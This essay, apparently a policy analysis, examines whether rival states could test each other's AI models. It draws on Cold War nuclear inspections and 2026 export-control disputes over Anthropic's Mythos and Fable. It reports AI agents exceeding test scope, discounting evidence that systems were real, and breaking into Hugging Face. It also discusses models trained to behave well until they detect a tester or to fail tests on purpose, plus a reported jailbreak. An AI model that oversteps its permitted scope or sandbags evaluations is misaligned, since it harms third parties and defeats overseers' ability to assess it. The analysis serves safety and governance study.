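Anthropic eventually disclosed four incidents and analyzed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and continued the task. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned and reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment.

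AISI, a government tester, had similar trouble. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of the institute's cyber tests. After this and another incident, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and its models had also gone beyond the scope of AISI's July test. AISI is among the most experienced testers in the world, so a new inspectorate should not expect to do better at first.

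The number of attempts that a good test needs makes an accident more likely. Suppose a model leaves its permitted area in only one attempt in 1,000, a figure invented for illustration. Over a campaign of 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A tester can lower the risk by running fewer attempts, but it then becomes more likely to miss an ability that appears only occasionally.

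Any tester would have to treat a rival's model as hostile software. The model could cause accidents, as friendly models already do, and the rival may have trained it to behave well until it recognizes the tester's network. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights. A sensible tester would run the model on machines with no connection to the internet or to the tester's other systems, in a place that holds nothing else worth stealing. CAISI already faces a version of this problem whenever it runs a downloaded Chinese model.

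However, an isolated model may look weaker than it is because it cannot download the tools it would normally use. The two states would also still have to agree on whose computers to use. For a closed model, the host's seem more realistic. Although the host could then learn the questions, the testing state can write new ones, whereas the host cannot take back a copied model.

The two states would also need to agree on what happens after an escape. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, everyone involved was subject to American law, and California sued OpenAI in November. But if a Chinese model that Americans were testing broke into a hospital in a third country, Beijing would blame the Americans for failing to contain it, and Washington might suspect that the Chinese had trained it to escape. The logs could help establish who was at fault, but neither government would want to hand them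 over because they would also contain the tester's questions and the model's best attacks.

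## Cases from 2026: requests for foreign access and limits on it

In April 2026, at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic refused. At the time, it was limiting the model to around 40 organizations because Mythos was so good at finding software flaws. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue, a type of unofficial conversation that often precedes formal talks.

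The New York Times broke the story in May, and Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarizes it. Officials at the White House National Security Council were reportedly alarmed by the request. Unnamed American officials also told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, but their judgment about another government's decision is hard to check. A participant in a Track 2 meeting can propose an idea that their government would disown if it went badly, so an approved request and a researcher's own initiative would look the same to the other side.

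### Testing Mythos and using it

Telecomlive describes the request only as one for access, which could mean testing, ordinary use or both. The difference is small with Mythos, which Anthropic was sharing so that companies could find and repair holes in their own software. A Chinese bank with the same access would run the model on its code and get a list of flaws. A Chinese inspector checking whether the model crosses the Beijing red line on cyberattacks might run it on real software and get a similar list. Either could use the flaws they found against American computers.

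The two states could separate testing from use by agreeing that the inspector would work only on simulated networks and leave the transcripts behind. A bank would have no reason to accept these conditions, since it gains nothing from knowing the flaws in a simulated network. A request for access under these conditions would therefore be more believable as a request for a test, although the inspector would still learn how capable the model was.

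China also had a defensive reason to ask for access. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a government that promotes open AI to the world but privately fears a closed American model it cannot access. A state that expects a rival to use Mythos against it will want to know what the model can find. The United States wanted to test new models before its allies did for much the same reason.

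Mythos was available only to a short list of approved organizations, so the usual argument that a test adds little to what a rival can already buy does not apply. Resellers could supply ordinary Claude models to China, but joining that list under a false name would have been much harder. Almost any access for a Chinese tester would therefore have been new access to one of the best hacking tools.

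### The June export controls

Anthropic itself decided to refuse access in April, but two months later the US government took over that decision. On June 12, the same week that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

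According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. The company could not block only its foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with Anthropic, that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

The publicly stated reason was a jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that the government had received a warning about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and repair its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without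 a jailbreak.

The reported fear of Chinese access has much weaker support. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak and the controls with the company.

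The suspicion is a plausible motive. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists anxiety about China's access to the best models among the forces behind American policy. But that anxiety would exist even without a breach, so it is poor evidence of one.

### Whether asking a model a question is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that the company now needs a license for certain transactions. The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

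Both grounds are open to challenge. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered all foreigners, including those from close allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The more important question for a treaty is whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Release normally means handing over or revealing something like source code. A person who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights, architecture or code.

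Commerce had itself taken the narrower view for years. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as an export only if the provider transferred the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote use. As Mayer Brown points out, the bill suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

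The government's best reply is probably that selling Fable's answers gives away some of the technology if a rival can train its own model on enough of them, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude object code. The mere possibility of extracting technology with great effort has therefore not counted as release before.

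The essay seems to have the better argument on existing law, but it does less to answer the security concern. A working attack written by Mythos is dangerous as soon as someone reads it, even if no one trains a model on it. The essay also mentions a theory by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that would fit this case better. Under it, individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. That could apply to some answers produced in a red-line test, but Commerce aimed its letter at the models themselves.

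An American customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

### What the controls would mean for an inspector

If Commerce was right, a Chinese inspector would need a license to ask a closed American model a single question, even in a supervised room in San Francisco. Testing would still be possible, because the government that signed the treaty could also issue the license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second Commerce letter, dated June 26, that lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for the organizations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. A treaty annex could name a team of inspectors in the same way.

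Commerce would still have to find that the risk of the inspectors passing what they learned to Chinese military intelligence was acceptable. That finding would be difficult to make about officials sent by the Chinese state, and opponents in Washington could challenge it simply by quoting the June 12 letter.

On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and by July 1 Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

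A treaty would have to guard against this kind of interruption. A foreign team halfway through a 30-day test on June 12 would have run out of time before access returned. The order also made no exception for friendly foreign testers, such as the staff of Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A state that wanted to stop an embarrassing test could cite a security emergency, and the tester would have no quick way to check whether the emergency was real.

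### What China's October draft would let a tester do

On October 16, China proposed to add 40 technologies to its catalog of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban 14 and restrict the other 26. In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the restricted group could include AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters and models with certain world-leading abilities.

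In an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, China's commerce ministry said that restricted technology counts as exported if it moves from inside China to outside (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Installing a restricted model on foreign computers would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website would not.

An American tester could therefore query even a restricted Chinese model over the internet without an export license, but the Chinese developer would need a license to supply a copy to run on American government machines. The ministry said that lower-risk arrangements, such as a Chinese company running the model in its own cloud abroad, could qualify for an automatic license. A company could use such an arrangement to let testers work on its servers in a third country, though the ministry had commercial deployment in mind and might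 treat a foreign government's tests differently.

It is less clear what would happen if the tester asked for more than the model's answers. The ministry's list of uncontrolled services covers what customers buy. It does not include letting an outsider read a model's internal activations, so a developer that wanted to offer this would be wise to ask the ministry first.

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft exempts models whose weights are already public and gives automatic licenses for publishing new ones. Kimi K3 would be exempt even though it is over the size threshold. A Chinese company could therefore publish a large model almost automatically, yet would need a proper license to give one private copy to one inspector. This makes sense as industrial policy, since China wants its open models to spread, but it doesn't make closed models easier to inspect.

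The outright bans are a bigger problem for testing red lines. They would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defense or critical infrastructure. They would also cover technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. Technology for finding software flaws with AI would be restricted but not banned. Testers checking the Beijing red line on cyberattacks would look for abilities close to these last two. The ministry was speaking of restricted models when it said that remote use falls outside the controls, so testers could not assume that the same holds for banned ones.

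China has already begun to collect information on technology exports. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce announcement that accompanied the draft, requires exporters to register before exporting any listed technology until the final catalog takes effect. They must name the recipient, the destination and the intended use. The announcement lists the transactions that require registration, such as selling a technology abroad or licensing it for use there. The list does not include a foreigner's use of a model on a computer in China, though the ministry can add transactions.

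| What the foreign tester gets | American position before June 12 | Commerce's letter of June 12 | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers over the internet | Not an export | License needed | Not controlled for restricted models |
| Use of the model inside the host state | Probably not an export | License needed | Not among the listed transactions |
| A private copy of the weights | Probably an export | License needed | License needed for restricted models |

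China's draft treats remote use much as American officials had treated it until June. It would keep the weakest kind of test possible and put the strongest kind under government control. Commerce was briefly unwilling to allow even the weakest kind for an American model as dangerous as Mythos. The public could comment on the Chinese draft until November 15, so the final catalog may differ.

The ministry said the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country, and analysts quoted by Global Times said it would not impede technological exchange. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead describes it as the latest Chinese move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. Both descriptions can be true, because China has revised this catalog several times since 2001 and now has AI models it thinks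 are worth protecting.

### The official dialogue

The United States and China kept talking throughout. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI. According to Chan, by the time China published its draft in October, the two governments had made progress in their talks on AI safety and governance and on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

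A notification mechanism does not require access to models. If Chinese AI agents escaped from a test and attacked an American company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, China could tell the United States which systems they had reached and when, without describing the model or handing over the logs. Even a short warning would help the United States tell an accident from a deliberate attack, although it would also reveal that the model was capable of such an attack.

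But the mechanism cannot replace testing, because it depends on a state reporting its own accidents honestly and is used only after something has gone wrong. A model that crossed a red line in a laboratory and harmed nobody might never lead to a notice.

American opponents of going further have a strong case on Mythos itself. Access to such a model is valuable to a rival whatever the stated purpose, and after access ends, the rival's experts will still know about the flaws the model found. The alarm over the Singapore request is therefore reasonable even if the request was sincere. The copying allegations against Chinese companies add to the distrust.

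These points are much weaker against talks about testing methods, which Singer, a supporter of engagement, proposed before the May summit. Washington could also learn from such talks. Chatham House says American policy is driven partly by uncertainty about what the technology can do, and the dispute over Fable's jailbreak was partly about how to judge a test result.

Chinese officials say they also want dialogue. In the Xinhua interview, the commerce ministry's spokesperson called for cooperation with all countries, on the basis of mutual respect and equality, to prevent the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over AI. The ministry defended the ban on malicious-code technology partly on the grounds that non-state groups might obtain it, which American officials also worry about. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, believes the two sides can build AI safety despite their distrust.

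Equal terms will be difficult to arrange if the dialogue ever turns to access, because the United States has more closed models to protect. Washington could object that an exchange would expose more American models than Chinese ones, and Beijing could call a refusal unequal.

Neither government let the other test a closed model in any of these cases. The reported request to test one came through an unofficial meeting, and the company turned it down. Judging by their conduct in 2026, the two states will discuss risks and testing methods well before they share models. Sharing a closed model would give a rival the technology that both governments spent part of the year writing rules to protect.

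## Historical record: nuclear rivals inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union once refused each other access, much as the United States and China do now. In 1963 they gave up on a full ban on nuclear tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1988 each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and by then American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory. China also let American weapons scientists into its laboratories for a time.

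### Khrushchev's objection to inspectors

A full test ban had to cover underground explosions, but American scientists said distant instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of a fixed number of suspicious tremors each year. In August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans proposed 20 inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets said they might allow two or three.

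In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the American minimum still exceeded the Soviet maximum by only four or five visits a year. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, argued in a message that the two sides should be able to close the gap (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

Moscow's stated objection was espionage. In November 1961 it withdrew its offer and said that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The next year the American ambassador reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In a letter published by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy tried to meet the objection by pointing to an earlier American offer to accept any reasonable security measures on the inspectors' journey, provided that they could confirm they had reached the right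 place and could examine it freely.

Khrushchev refused to allow even a single inspection when he met Kennedy's envoy, Harriman, in the Kremlin in July 1963. Harriman recorded the meeting in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev compared the American promise not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

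At the same meeting, Khrushchev said he would still accept "black boxes", or unmanned seismic stations, on Soviet soil. He also offered to let Western inspectors watch railway junctions, ports and airfields for signs of a surprise attack, if Soviet inspectors could do the same in the West. When Harriman asked about missile bases, Khrushchev said no.

The powers settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without inspectors. They kept testing underground, setting off almost 500 explosions between 1976 and 1990 alone.

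### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, partly because of a dispute over how well distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions. Analysts convert the magnitude of a tremor, M, into an explosive yield, q, with a formula of the form

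M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The constants A and B in the yield formula come from past explosions of known yield. The correction is needed because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan, where the Soviets did much of their testing. When American analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska without the correction, they got 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the United States used only about half the correction that the data suggested for Soviet tests. The United States then repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

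President Reagan wanted a closer measurement, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes it. How fast the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. Soviet officials agreed to consider the method only if it was "non-intrusive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. They meant that it must not also reveal how the bomb was built.

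The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspecting each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, with one explosion in Nevada on August 17 and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14. A 105-page agreement set the rules. In Nevada, 45 Soviet staff lived at a base camp while the Americans conducted six other nuclear tests at the same site. Fences enclosed the cables that ran from the Soviet instruments toward the bomb, and signs warned that guards could use deadly force.

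Each side could also search the other's luggage. Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from Semipalatinsk in crates belonging to three Americans. The US government called it a misunderstanding and did not send the three back. Rock samples can be sensitive because an analyst who knows the rock at a test site can work out the site's bias correction.

Each side also openly gave the other the yields and geology of five of its past tests, along with core samples of rock. An American official said his side had never seen Soviet yields before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) calls this the first time the two countries had agreed to share data from their testing programs.

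The result slightly embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140, the planned yield. The CORRTEX measurement was within its claimed margin of error, a factor of 1.3, but a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found that seismic methods could be about as accurate once analysts knew the local rock.

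CORRTEX was also more intrusive than it looked, because an inspector had to know a good deal about how the host had set up the bomb to get an accurate reading. An error of one meter in the distance to the bomb shifted the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons, and the bomb's position inside its canister could change the apparent yield three- or fourfold.

A tester can sometimes gain accuracy without coming closer. If one seismic method is accurate to within a factor K, and Z such methods have independent errors, van der Vink and Paine give the combined uncertainty as

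F = K^(1/√Z).

Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 if their errors are independent. Several independent tests of an AI model might narrow the uncertainty in the same way. But tests that all rely on the same way of prompting the model would miss the same things, so combining them would narrow the uncertainty by less.

The experiment led to a new protocol, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. The protocol (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1974) lets each side use the cable method on any of the other's tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. If the host carries out fewer than two such tests in any of the first five years, the other side may measure two of the host's largest tests instead, so a host cannot avoid measurement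 just by staying below 50 kilotons.

Van der Vink and Paine doubt that the dispute was really about accuracy. They argue that opponents of a full test ban in Washington used the dispute to delay further limits on testing, and that CORRTEX suited this purpose because it cannot detect a secret test. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that championed seismic monitoring. But he and van der Vink quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy soon after leaving office. A demand for deeper access to AI models could also be meant to prevent an agreement.

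### A warhead on the Black Sea

On July 5, 1989, American scientists held a gamma-ray detector about 70 centimeters from the center of a nuclear warhead aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had organized the visit to test whether radiation detectors could verify a ban on nuclear weapons at sea. Cochran, who led the American team, later heard that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had ordered the navy to provide the warhead over the strenuous objections of a weapons laboratory's director (*The Black Sea Experiment*, 2011).

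The Soviets limited the measurement to ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce the limit. Cochran and a colleague still collected about 24 minutes of data by adding "setup and calibration" periods before the official count.

The readings showed that the warhead contained uranium and plutonium, and that the uranium had been through a reactor before enrichment. The American team concluded that such a short measurement from a few positions contained too little data to work out a sensitive design from scratch, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed.

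According to Cochran, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory searched its library of American warhead designs for the features that best fitted the *Slava* readings. He was told that it identified a two-stage weapon fueled by highly enriched uranium. Cochran thinks this did Soviet security no harm, and he may be right, but his team had underestimated what an expert could do with the data. The team also published its analysis in *Science*, and Cochran suspects that Chinese scientists repeated the exercise.

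The risk for AI is similar. A rival with strong models of its own has the equivalent of Livermore's library, and it can reanalyze test transcripts whenever it finds a better method. A host may therefore be wrong to judge the transcripts harmless just because nobody could rebuild the model from them.

The Soviets also revealed one of their spying methods. Their team flew helicopters with neutron detectors past the ship and detected the warhead from about 70 meters away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) calls the system "Sovietnik" and says it belonged to the Soviet Navy. Some months later, Soviet scientists told Cochran that the navy used it to count the warheads on the decks of American ships to within one.

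The experiment's effect is hard to judge. In December 1989 Colin Powell, the top American general, rejected a proposal to move such weapons ashore, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. In the autumn of 1991 the two presidents each pledged to remove them from surface ships anyway, without a treaty or any joint verification. Cochran believes that demonstrations influence politicians more than reports do, but the Cold War was ending, and the presidents might well have made the pledges without the experiment.

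### Living at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits afterward. They made more than 230 inspections in the first year, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A later count posted by the Federation of American Scientists lists 452 inspections by American teams and 270 foreign teams escorted at American sites. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s, the best known of the banned missiles, in May 1991, according to Harahan (2019), the American inspection agency's official historian, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

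In *The INF Treaty*, General Lajoie, who was in charge of the American inspectors, describes complete access to the missiles before the first Soviet elimination. A state can grant a rival such access much more easily when it is about to destroy the weapons.

Each side also kept a permanent post at one of the other's factories. The Soviets watched a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. They measured cargo large enough to be a missile stage and patrolled the fence, always under escort. About 30 Americans at a time watched a plant at Votkinsk and lived on two and a half acres. They had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave the compound and were often refused.

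The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk was hard to inspect. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made long-range missiles that the treaty allowed. The Americans therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railway car, to check that each departing missile was of the permitted kind. The Soviets had to let a rival X-ray some of their best working missiles to prove that they were not making banned ones.

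In early 1990 the Soviets raised concerns about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, how the two sides would jointly operate the scanning machine, and whether it was safe, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. On March 1 the inspectors asked to scan a missile and the Soviets refused. The missile stayed in a building under American watch until March 9, when plant officials moved it out. They opened the canister so that the inspectors could look at the missile, but did not let them scan it. Two more missiles left that day without a scan.

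Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on changes to the procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. The Soviets' readiness to open the canister suggests that they worried less about inspectors seeing inside it than about a recording that experts could take home and study. The host of an AI test might likewise let inspectors watch a model work for a week but refuse to let them take the logs.

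Because the Americans at the post checked every missile that left the plant, they could also count how many permitted missiles the Soviet Union was making.

Inspection rights also expired. The American post was due to last 13 years, though the later START treaty on long-range missiles extended it. In 2018, when Washington accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, a Russian deputy foreign minister called American demands to look at Russia's missile production "extremely intrusive" (The Moscow Times, 2018). He complained that the Americans had refused to let Russians look inside American submarines under another treaty, and said any inspections should take place in both countries. The following year, the United States left the treaty that banned the missile.

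### START and the logic of quotas

START, signed in 1991, provided for inspections of long-range missiles. Each side declared how many it had and where, and the other could check a limited number of these claims. The treaty allowed 15 visits a year to verify declared data and 10 to count the warheads on missiles that the inspectors chose. Its 2010 successor, New START, allowed a total of 18 inspections a year.

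During a warhead count, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors saw how many there were but not their exact shape. This is an early form of managed access, in which the host may hide sensitive things as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. Under New START, inspectors could also use neutron detectors to check the host's claim that an object was non-nuclear.

A small quota of inspections can deter cheating because the host does not know which missiles the inspectors will pick. If ten of 100 missiles carry an extra warhead and the inspectors check ten at random, they have about a 67% chance of finding at least one violation. A state that wants a real military advantage must cheat on many missiles, which makes the cheating easier to detect.

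This logic applies poorly to AI. A developer has only a few frontier models, so inspectors could test them all. But a random sample of prompts to each model would almost certainly miss the one in billions that produces a working design for a pathogen.

### The laboratory exchanges with China

The American exchanges with China were not based on a treaty. They grew out of visits between physicists in the late 1970s. Hecker (2026) gives a first-hand account of them in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker directed Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997 and championed the exchanges.

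In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. At his request, his hosts let him take rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze. In 1990 five more Americans visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Three of them worked on foreign intelligence, and the Chinese knew that these three were not full-fledged weapons scientists. According to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese bombs more precisely.

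China got less access in return. When Chinese weapons scientists visited the American laboratories in 1994, they asked to see the Nevada test site, and the US Department of Energy refused. China gained American expertise in guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The United States also wanted China to have this expertise, because it feared that Chinese material might be stolen or sold.

Even hosts who shared a great deal withheld some information. In October 1994, Hecker and four colleagues spent several days with China's weapons designers in Mianyang. The visitors found their hosts candid and heard that China wanted a few more tests to make its weapons safer. That same week, the designers' institute exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge. He cites a later book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which says the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced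 generation of warheads.

The US government approved a formal program in July 1994. Officials from six departments and agencies supervised it closely and confined it mainly to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998, the most important one demonstrated how to secure nuclear material, over a week in Beijing.

The program ended within a year. A House committee led by Christopher Cox first investigated whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 it began investigating the weapons laboratories as well. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee reported in May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on the W-88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research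 Service's *China*. By then, Los Alamos had fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, amid press reports of Chinese spying.

Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing secrets to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted data, and the judge apologized to him for his treatment, though Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious. China denied all the allegations, and the Arms Control Association notes that some of the committee's own members questioned the report.

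The joint projects cannot explain the loss of the W-88 information, because they began two years after the informant came forward. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as the source. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, insisted in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. But the controls did not keep the program from ending once Congress and the press had linked Chinese visitors with stolen warhead information. Resuming the exchanges was still a sensitive subject in 2014, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*.

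A program to test AI models would start under similar suspicion, because the US government has already accused Chinese companies of copying American models. If a Chinese model improved suddenly during testing, many people would blame the tests, and the host would struggle to prove that nothing had leaked through them.

### Warheads and models

An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one. INF and START inspectors mostly needed to identify and count objects, and they could answer many of their questions with a tape measure. To find out what an AI model can do, by contrast, an inspector has to have someone run it.

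The closest nuclear parallel to testing a rival's AI model is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side watched the other detonate a nuclear weapon and measured its yield from outside. A bomb's yield resembles a model's score on a dangerous task because both measure an ability that the owner might prefer to keep secret. The superpowers did reveal yields once they had agreed on a limit. Unlike a nuclear test, however, a model test can leave a working attack in the logs, which the inspector could reuse.

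Testers also have more reason to worry about hidden capabilities with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state could build a weaker bomb for a demonstration test, which is one reason the protocol covers ordinary tests above a set size. An AI host could present its real model but train it beforehand to fail the tests.

Nuclear verification was slow as well. The INF inspections began in July 1988, and the X-ray machine at Votkinsk took another 21 months to start work. Under the threshold treaty, if a host moves a test or raises its planned yield past 50 kilotons after the other side has chosen its measurements, the other side may choose again. The host must then normally wait at least 180 days before testing. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 between April and September 2026. The parties to an AI agreement could not negotiate new rules for each model, but they could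 follow the threshold treaty's approach. Its rules apply to any test above a certain size, whatever device the host explodes, and AI rules could likewise apply to any model above an agreed threshold.

Private ownership does not rule out inspection by a rival state. Companies own American AI models, while governments own warheads. Soviet inspectors were nonetheless stationed for years at the gate of Hercules's privately owned missile plant at Magna. But Hercules had a single government customer for its missiles and would have found it hard to object. An AI company sells worldwide and has more to lose from inspection.

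The analogy between nuclear inspection and AI testing is strongest on reciprocity. Khrushchev in 1963 and the Russian minister in 2018 both wanted inspection to be mutual, and the agreements that worked gave each side the same rights, though those rights were not equally valuable. The Americans at Votkinsk watched a working missile plant, while the Soviets at Magna watched one that had stopped making the banned missiles. This is encouraging for AI because it shows that a state will sometimes accept equal rights with unequal exposure, and the United States has more closed models to protect than China. But the Soviet Union also got American missiles removed from Europe, and an American government would want something comparable.

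The practice of asking narrow questions also carries over to AI. Nuclear inspectors asked whether an explosion exceeded 150 kilotons, or whether a missile was of a banned type, so hosts could plan their fences and covers around the question. For warheads, scientists later built information barriers, devices that measure a secret and show only the agreed answer. "Is this model dangerous?" is too broad for a host to plan around. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn broad aims for AI into concrete claims that someone can check.

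Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about the comparison as a whole. He finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and that each followed a weaker one, as START followed INF. He argues that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than the verification problems nuclear states managed. But Baker considers checks on the chips that train models, which inspectors can count much as they counted missiles. His argument is much weaker for tests of what a finished model can do.

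## Prototypes: tests that return a result without exposing the model

Inspectors could identify a missile with a tape measure, but measuring the plutonium in a warhead can reveal how the warhead is built. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted a way to put the two countries' surplus weapon material under permanent inspection without revealing warhead designs. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that much of this material was still in secret forms, including intact warhead parts. Waiting for the two countries to convert it all to unclassified forms could have delayed inspection by decades.

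### A measurement that nobody sees

The three parties concluded that every measurement method they could think of might reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw readings. They therefore put the instruments behind an information barrier, so inspectors would see only an agreed result.

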